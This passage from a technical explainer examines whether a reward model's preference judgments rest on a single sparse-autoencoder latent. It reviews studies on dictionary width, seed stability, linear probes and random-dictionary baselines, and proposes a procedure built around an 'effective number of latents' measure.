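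On average, the adapter steered 95 latents at a time in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model. On the 2B model, it reduced the loss from 6.99 to 2.58, nearly matching the 2.19 reached by ordinary preference training of the whole model. On the 9B model, it reached 2.46, better than the 2.74 from training the whole model. A fixed steering vector, the same for every input, reduced the loss much less. If a single latent were enough, the L1 penalty should have pushed the adapter towards using only that one.

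A stronger L1 penalty would have given smaller numbers than 95 and 58, so these aren't counts of preference features. The researchers tried several penalty strengths and chose a compromise between sparsity and loss. The adapter also lowered the loss in ways that harmed the model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53% to 7% in the 2B model and from 76% to zero in the 9B model. Some of the steered latents may therefore help satisfy the training objective without representing anything people would recognise as quality.

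To see which kinds of latent mattered, Ferrao and colleagues used automatic labels to pick out *alignment* latents, for concepts such as honesty and safety, and *style* latents, for punctuation, lists and other formatting. They then switched off the adapter's steering of each group:

| Steering switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment latents | 2.63 | 2.67 |
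| Style latents | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Switching off the style latents did far more damage than switching off the alignment latents in the 2B model, and considerably more in the 9B model. The 2B model's dictionary has more style latents than alignment latents, but the 9B model's has fewer, so group size can't explain both results. The labels are only moderately reliable. Their agreement with human labels ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Still, a researcher who kept only the most influential latent from this adapter could easily end up with one for formatting.

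In the 9B model, switching off the alignment latents raised the loss by 0.21 and switching off the style latents raised it by 0.75. Switching off both raised it by 1.64, more than the 0.96 expected if the effects simply added. Part of the gap probably comes from the loss function, which rises faster as a ranking gets worse. Another part may come from latents in one group compensating when the other is switched off. In that case, testing one latent at a time would make each look less important than it is.

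### Many concepts in the preference data

Researchers can also study how many concepts explain people's preference labels, before any reward model learns from them. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They used a separate text-embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, took the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences.

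Their dictionaries have only 32 latents, of which four are active on an average pair. Each latent can be positive or negative, so it can represent a concept whichever answer contains more of it. A language model described each latent, and the researchers discarded descriptions that didn't match the latent's activations on other pairs.

They then fitted a separate regression for each latent $j$:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

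where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Because each latent has its own regression, two interchangeable latents can both have a large $\beta_j$. Including $\ell$ also reduces the chance that a latent ranks highly just because it tracks length. Without it, the researchers found latents of this kind among the preferences.

Across five of the datasets, 47 latents, about nine per dataset, significantly predicted which answer people preferred. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and other formatting raised it by 19. In another dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts, not because the annotators opposed it. The same concept could also have opposite effects in different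 datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH.

To measure how much these concepts explain, the researchers predicted the labels from all 32 latents together. The average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. By their calculation, the latents achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. A few dozen concepts therefore capture most of the predictable preference signal in these datasets but leave out roughly a third of what the reward model learned.

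These results describe the data, not the inside of any reward model. The latents come from a different model's text embeddings, and a reward model could represent the same concepts with other features or ignore some of them. However, one experiment links the latents to a reward model's behavior. The researchers took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest activation on the refusal latent, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable change elsewhere. A reward model can evidently learn how to treat refusals without changing much else, which is hard to reconcile with a single undivided feature for all of its judgments.

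Movva and colleagues also tried dictionaries with 16, 32, 64 and 128 latents. Using more than 32 didn't improve predictions, and more of the latents repeated each other. The share of latents that were both distinct and well described fell from 39.3% at 32 latents to 29.2% at 128. (Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 18 out of 32, or 56%, which doesn't quite match.) The number of distinct concepts still rose, from 24 to 72 in one dataset, because the dictionary was four times as wide. The researchers describe the choice of width as a judgment call and chose 32 to balance coverage with ease of interpretation.

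## Testing whether a single-feature claim survives another dictionary

A researcher who reports a preference latent from one dictionary has chosen a width, and usually an L0 and a random seed. To find out how much the result depends on these choices, they can repeat the analysis on other dictionaries for the same activations. The number of preference latents will probably change, but if the model has a single preference feature, the preference latents in every dictionary should be versions or pieces of that feature.

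### The procedure

1. Train or obtain dictionaries for one layer of the reward model at several widths, with several L0 values at each width and several random seeds.
2. Match latents between dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and by whether they are active on the same text.
3. Measure each latent's share of the reward margin, using preference pairs that played no part in choosing the latents.
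4. Ablate the leading latents one at a time, then together.
5. Report the residual's share of the margin.
6. Compare the best latent with a linear probe trained on the same activations.
7. Repeat the measurements with a randomly initialised dictionary.

Training the dictionaries takes the most computing time. Each dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the 27 dictionaries needed for three widths, three L0 values and three seeds would take about two weeks. Using one L0 throughout would save time but would be risky, because the best L0 changes with width. A safer way to save time is to use a single seed for most combinations of width and L0, and more seeds for a few.

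Using public dictionaries takes less compute than training new ones, but they may not be independent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so the collection is useful for comparing widths but not for testing whether a latent depends on the seed. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with a design called the archetypal dictionary. Its runs seemed to agree well, but they had all started from the same weights, and the advantage disappeared when the starting weights differed.

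At the layer the value head reads, latent $i$'s share of the margin on one pair is $c_i = \Delta z_i\,(w^\top d_i)$, from the exact division given earlier. At earlier layers, researchers have to estimate shares by ablation or from gradients.

To ablate a set of latents, it is best to subtract only their contributions from the original activation, which gives $h - \sum_i z_i d_i$ and keeps the residual. At the last layer, without normalisation, the effects of separate ablations add up exactly, so ablating the latents together gives no new information. At earlier layers, joint ablation can reveal latents that substitute for each other, and the joint effect is then the better measure of their importance.

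### The effective number of latents

It helps to summarise the shares with one number that doesn't depend on a cutoff for which latents count. The *effective number of latents* is

$$N = \frac{\big(\sum_i |c_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

If $k$ latents have equal shares and the rest have none, $N = k$. If one latent has nearly all of the total, $N$ is close to 1.

Here is an invented example. A reward model prefers one answer to another by a margin of 2.0, and two dictionaries divide that margin as follows:

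| | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the latents | 1.2, 0.2 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Share of the residual | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Largest latent, as part of the margin | 60% | 22.5% |
| Effective number of latents | 1.3 | 4.7 |

For the narrow dictionary, $N = 1.4^2/(1.2^2 + 0.2^2) = 1.96/1.48 \approx 1.3$. For the wide one, the shares add up to 1.7 and their squares to 0.615, so $N = 2.89/0.615 \approx 4.7$.

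The claim that the narrow dictionary has one dominant preference latent survives because it is only about that dictionary, but the broader claim that one latent causes most of the margin, whichever dictionary we use, doesn't. Whether the model has a single preference feature is still undecided and depends on how the latents match.

Suppose the three largest latents in the wide dictionary are pieces of the large latent in the narrow one. Their shares add up to 1.2, the same as before. Suppose the latent with a share of 0.2 matches the narrow dictionary's small latent, and the one with 0.3 is new and represents something the narrow dictionary left in its residual. Counting the three pieces as one group gives shares of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and $N$ falls from 4.7 to 1.8. One group then accounts for most of the margin in both dictionaries, and the claim survives in a weaker form. But if the three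 latents represent correctness, politeness and length, the narrow dictionary had merged them, and 4.7 is the more informative number.

$N$ leaves out the residual. In the narrow dictionary, the residual's share is half the leading latent's, and counting it as one more latent would raise $N$ from 1.3 to 2.2. Even 2.2 may be too low, since the residual can contain several features.

**Near-duplicate latents** make $N$ too high. Two latents with almost the same direction and equal shares give $N = 2$, although they add almost the same thing to the activation. Grouping such latents before calculating $N$ solves this if the matching works.

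**Cancelling shares** can also make $N$ too high. Suppose one latent contributes 2.0 points to a margin of 2.0, and two others contribute 1.5 and −1.5. Then $N = 25/8.5 \approx 2.9$, although removing the last two together would leave the margin unchanged. Delisle and Tan found latents whose contributions to the activation cancelled in this way. Cancellation across pairs makes $N$ too low. A latent that adds a point on half of the pairs and subtracts a point on the other half has an average share of zero, so an $N$ calculated from average shares leaves it out.

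$N$ can therefore differ depending on whether we calculate it for each pair or from average shares. If good answers come in ten equally common styles and a wide dictionary has one latent for each, the whole margin on any given pair may come from the latent for that pair's style, so $N = 1$ for every pair. But the ten latents have equal average shares, which give $N = 10$. Reporting both numbers would show that different latents account for the margin on different pairs.

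Very different lists can also have the same $N$. A list of one latent with a share of 1.0 and a thousand with shares of 0.001 gives $N \approx 4.0$, as does a list of four latents with equal shares. Printing the largest shares next to $N$ helps tell such lists apart.

### Matching latents

Decoder cosine compares what two latents add to the reconstruction. But even the pieces of one split feature can fall below the kind of similarity threshold that Leask and colleagues used. Suppose good answers come in many styles. The narrow dictionary's latent then points almost exactly along the shared direction $p$, while a wide latent for one style points along $p + s\,c_1$, where $s$ is how strong the style is relative to $p$. Their cosine similarity is about

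$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

which is 0.71 for $s = 1$ and 0.55 for $s = 1.5$. With a threshold of 0.7, the first would be a match and the second a new latent, although both contain the whole of $p$.

Co-activation can detect the second case, because the wide latent is active only where the narrow one is. It is best measured as the fraction of the wide latent's activations on which the narrow latent is also active, which would be close to 1. An ordinary correlation would be only about 0.32 if the wide latent covered a tenth of the narrow one's cases and both were rare. But co-activation alone would not detect absorption. In the earlier refusal example, the general and specific latents never activate together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Researchers should therefore examine latents that match on either co-activation or decoder cosine similarity.

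A latent whose decoder direction closely matches a feature may still fail to activate when that feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal in which 22 known features each had a matching decoder direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.90. Two of the matching latents never activated when their feature was present in a well-trained dictionary, and up to 17 never did in a degraded one.

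### How well dictionaries agree across seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the sixth feedforward sublayer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

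The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained, and was still about 35% with nine dictionaries for Pythia. Agreement was lower in wider dictionaries and in TopK dictionaries with a higher $K$, and it rose with longer training. L1 dictionaries agreed more than TopK ones. The effect of width fits the 94% agreement that Leask and colleagues found between two GPT-2 dictionaries of only 3,072 latents, although the two studies also matched latents differently.

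Some of the latents that didn't reappear were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description scored 0.87 at predicting when the latent was active. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A preference latent could have an equally convincing label and still not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

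In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in 5% or fewer.

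These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, used dictionaries twice as wide and studied a feedforward sublayer instead of the main stream of activations. Both studies found that more training improves stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

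Removing randomly chosen stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable latents because those are active less often. If reward models behave like GPT-2, a preference latent with a large share of the margin therefore has a better than average chance of reappearing in another dictionary. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

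A few seeds give only a rough estimate of the probability that a given latent reappears. If it reappears in all of four new runs, a 95% lower bound on that probability is $0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$. If it reappears in all of ten, the bound is 0.74. Fewer runs may be enough in practice, since most latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared either almost always or almost never.

A latent that fails to reappear in another dictionary doesn't refute the claim that the model has a single preference feature, because the new dictionary may represent the same information with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries lay in similar lower-dimensional subspaces. They then trained dictionaries on synthetic data with 100 features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries recovered the plane, but the features in it reappeared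 only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time.

The same could happen with preference. In the earlier toy case, one run might find separate latents for correctness and courtesy, while another might find the diagonal latent between them. For an answer with both properties compared with one that has neither, $N$ would be 1.8 in the first run and 1 in the second, but the plane would contribute all 3 points in both. Measuring the contribution of the whole subspace is more reliable here, but it leaves the feature count unsettled, because a plane can contain more than one independent direction.

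Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that a latent is correct. If a dictionary is too narrow, training pushes every run to merge length with correctness, and the merged latent may reappear every time. Across two of the studies, the most reproducible of three dictionary designs was not the most accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues found that JumpReLU dictionaries were more stable than TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, which were about equally stable. But when Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered only 7% to 9%.

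### What a linear probe adds

We can estimate how well a single direction can predict which answer people preferred by training a linear probe on the preference labels. If the probe is right on 90% of new pairs and the best latent on 75%, the latent misses much of the preference information that a single direction can capture. If they do equally well, the latent is sufficient for those pairs, although both might depend on a confound such as length.

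In general, dictionaries haven't had much of an advantage over probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested dictionaries in conditions where they might be expected to help: with as few as two training examples, with one class making up only 5% of the data, and with up to half of the labels flipped at random. The researchers added latent-based probes to a set of standard methods and used validation data to choose among them all. On average, the added probes didn't improve the results. Shi and colleagues add that, in direct comparisons, the latent-based probes did worse on average than logistic regression in every condition, though they did better on some datasets.

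Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels were more optimistic in an early post about this work, but later added a note that the results had become "substantially more negative". Ordinary probes had done as well even in the interpretability case studies that most interested them. Probes on latents improved when they combined activations from many tokens, but most of this advantage disappeared when they were compared with a logistic regression that learned which tokens to attend to. The same kind of regression might have closed much of the gap between latents and averaged raw activations in the earlier test on paraphrased answers.

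Given these results, the accuracy of a single latent is weak evidence for a single preference feature, because a probe's direction can be just as accurate while combining many features. The results don't count against such a feature either, since a model could have one that a probe finds more accurately than a dictionary does.

A researcher can also check whether a latent misses any preference information by removing its decoder direction from every activation and training a new probe. If accuracy falls to 50%, no other linear preference information remains. If accuracy stays high, there may be another feature, or the latent may be slightly misaligned with the only one. In the first worked example, the narrow dictionary's latent had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with $p$. Removing its direction would leave a component 0.58 times as long as $p$, which a probe could easily detect if there were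 little noise.

### Random dictionaries and benchmark scores

Zhang and colleagues' randomly initialised encoder supported a fairly accurate reward model after retraining, and random directions did nearly as well as chosen ones in *SparseRM*. Korznikov and colleagues tested such controls more systematically. They trained dictionaries in the usual way and compared them with three constrained versions:

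- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts everything else.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the best one or five latents predict a known concept, such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity without altering others.

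| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control did well on everything, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the controls match trained dictionaries is a little too strong. The frozen decoder came close on probing but not on editing, and the soft-frozen one did the reverse. The trained dictionary was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing across layers, models and designs. Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder also did markedly worse when Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing a few latents could control how a model identifies the indirect object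 of a sentence.

The results still weaken claims based on one latent. Among tens of thousands of latents, the best random one was only about three percentage points less accurate than the best trained one. If a preference latent separates 70% of pairs, that figure means little without the best random latent's accuracy for comparison.

A random dictionary is also a useful baseline for $N$. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the value head's weights. A frozen decoder would therefore probably need many latents to account for a margin, which makes a low $N$ in a trained dictionary more impressive. The frozen encoder is the harder test because its decoder can still learn to put much of the reward's direction into one latent.

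As another control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still scored high on how well a written description predicted their activity. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a problem that the description scores did not.

Researchers often cite benchmark scores as evidence that a dictionary is good enough to support a claim about its latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built the most widely used collection of benchmarks, *SAEBench* (2025), which includes tests of probing, absorption, written descriptions, unlearning and causal editing. Shi and colleagues reported that dictionaries did better than individual neurons and principal components on the probing and description tests.

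Shi and colleagues also report Chanin's 2026 audit of the benchmark. When he re-evaluated the same dictionary with new random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.2% of the average for some probing tests to 23% for one concept-removal test. In a panel with three training seeds, only 7 of 34 test configurations distinguished between dictionary designs better than chance. Two tests also failed a check on synthetic data. One of them ranked a dictionary built from 4,096 of the true directions, with exactly correct activations, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

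The audit's most relevant result here is from single-latent probing on the synthetic data. The best latent predicted known features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between latents and features was 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the dictionary. A latent can therefore detect a feature almost perfectly while pointing about 40 to 55 degrees away from it. This affects a preference claim because the latent's share of the margin depends on its direction. If the latent also points partly along something else that raises the value head's score, its share will include points that don't come from the feature.

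### Interventions with matched controls

Ablating a chosen latent nearly always changes the score somewhat, so the change needs a baseline too. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemma 3 chat models multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They measured the score of the correct letter minus that of the highest-scoring wrong letter, a quantity similar to the reward margin. They searched dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for ones that predicted errors.

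Many of these latents depended on formatting, the order of the answers or the topic. To filter them out, the researchers varied the prompt template and shuffled the options. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this and several other filters, and 55 went on to the main intervention test. In that test, they changed one latent at a time by setting it to zero, setting it to its average or raising it, and did the same with random latents that were active on the same kind of text.

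When the intervention was on the text of the question or the options, the chosen latents moved the margin by 0.187 on average and random ones by 0.146. The chosen latents also corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random ones. At the last token of the prompt, the random latents had the larger effect, 0.237 against 0.154. The direction of the effects wasn't stable when the prompt format or answer order changed.

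The chosen latents produced an average shift of 0.187, but their advantage over random latents was small and depended on where the researcher intervened. Without that comparison, the shift might have seemed like good evidence that the chosen latents influence the answer. The random latents weren't perfectly matched controls, since they could differ from the chosen ones in how often they were active and how large the edits were. After adjusting for edit size, the advantage was clear only for interventions at the text of the options.

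The researchers also adapted an existing method, HalluSAE, which ranks latents by their direct effect on the answer. Its latents moved the margin by 1.76 at the last token, more than ten times as much as the other chosen latents did, but didn't correct detectably more errors. They were active on a median of 58% of inputs, compared with about 0.13% for the other latents, and 95.5% of the latents with nonzero weight in HalluSAE's classifier failed the test for artefacts such as formatting. Ranking a reward model's latents this way could easily produce a dominant latent that responds to how an answer looks.

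Template changes would be a useful addition to the procedure for preference latents. If a latent's share of the margin disappears when both answers have the same length and formatting, the original share came largely from presentation.

### What would support or refute a single feature

The best support for a single preference feature would be one group of matched latents, or one direction they share, that accounts for most of the margin at every reasonable width, L0 and seed. The group could have one latent in a narrow dictionary and ten in a wide one. Ablating the group together should remove most of the margin, the residual should contribute little on any kind of answer, and random dictionaries shouldn't give the same results.

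Even this pattern leaves one alternative to the single-feature claim. In the earlier example, a wide dictionary has latents along $p + c_1$ for polite good answers and $p + c_2$ for correct ones. Each kind of answer scores 1 if the value head's output depends only on $p$, but also if it doesn't depend on $p$ and instead adds one point for politeness and one for correctness. In both cases, the part that the two latents share, $p + (c_1+c_2)/2$, contributes the full point and their difference contributes nothing, so comparing widths can't distinguish the two models.

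An answer that is both polite and correct can distinguish the two models, because its activation, $p + c_1 + c_2$, is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The dictionary comparison therefore needs edited answers that change each property separately and then both together. If adding politeness to a correct answer raises the score as much as adding correctness to a polite one, and neither change affects the latents for the other property, the claim of a single feature is hard to defend.

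More generally, two groups of latents would refute the single-feature claim if both kept large shares across widths and seeds, they remained separate after researchers removed any direction they shared, and researchers could change the score through one group while holding the other fixed. A rise in $N$ isn't enough. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic case from Makelov and colleagues with only two true features, in which a dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents. A large residual wouldn't refute the claim either, but it would prevent anyone from confirming it.

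If a narrow dictionary's preference latent splits at a larger width, fails to appear under another seed or does worse than a probe, the claim that this latent is the model's unit of preference becomes doubtful. The model might still have a single preference feature that another direction or a small subspace represents better.

None of the studies discussed here applied this whole procedure to preference latents. Zhang and colleagues varied width and L0 in a reward model but compared benchmark accuracy, and Movva and colleagues varied width on differences between text embeddings. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used two widths in ordinary chat models and treated the latents at each width as separate units. The last layer of a reward model with a linear value head would be the easiest place to start, because the shares are exact there and no later layer can compensate for an ablated latent.
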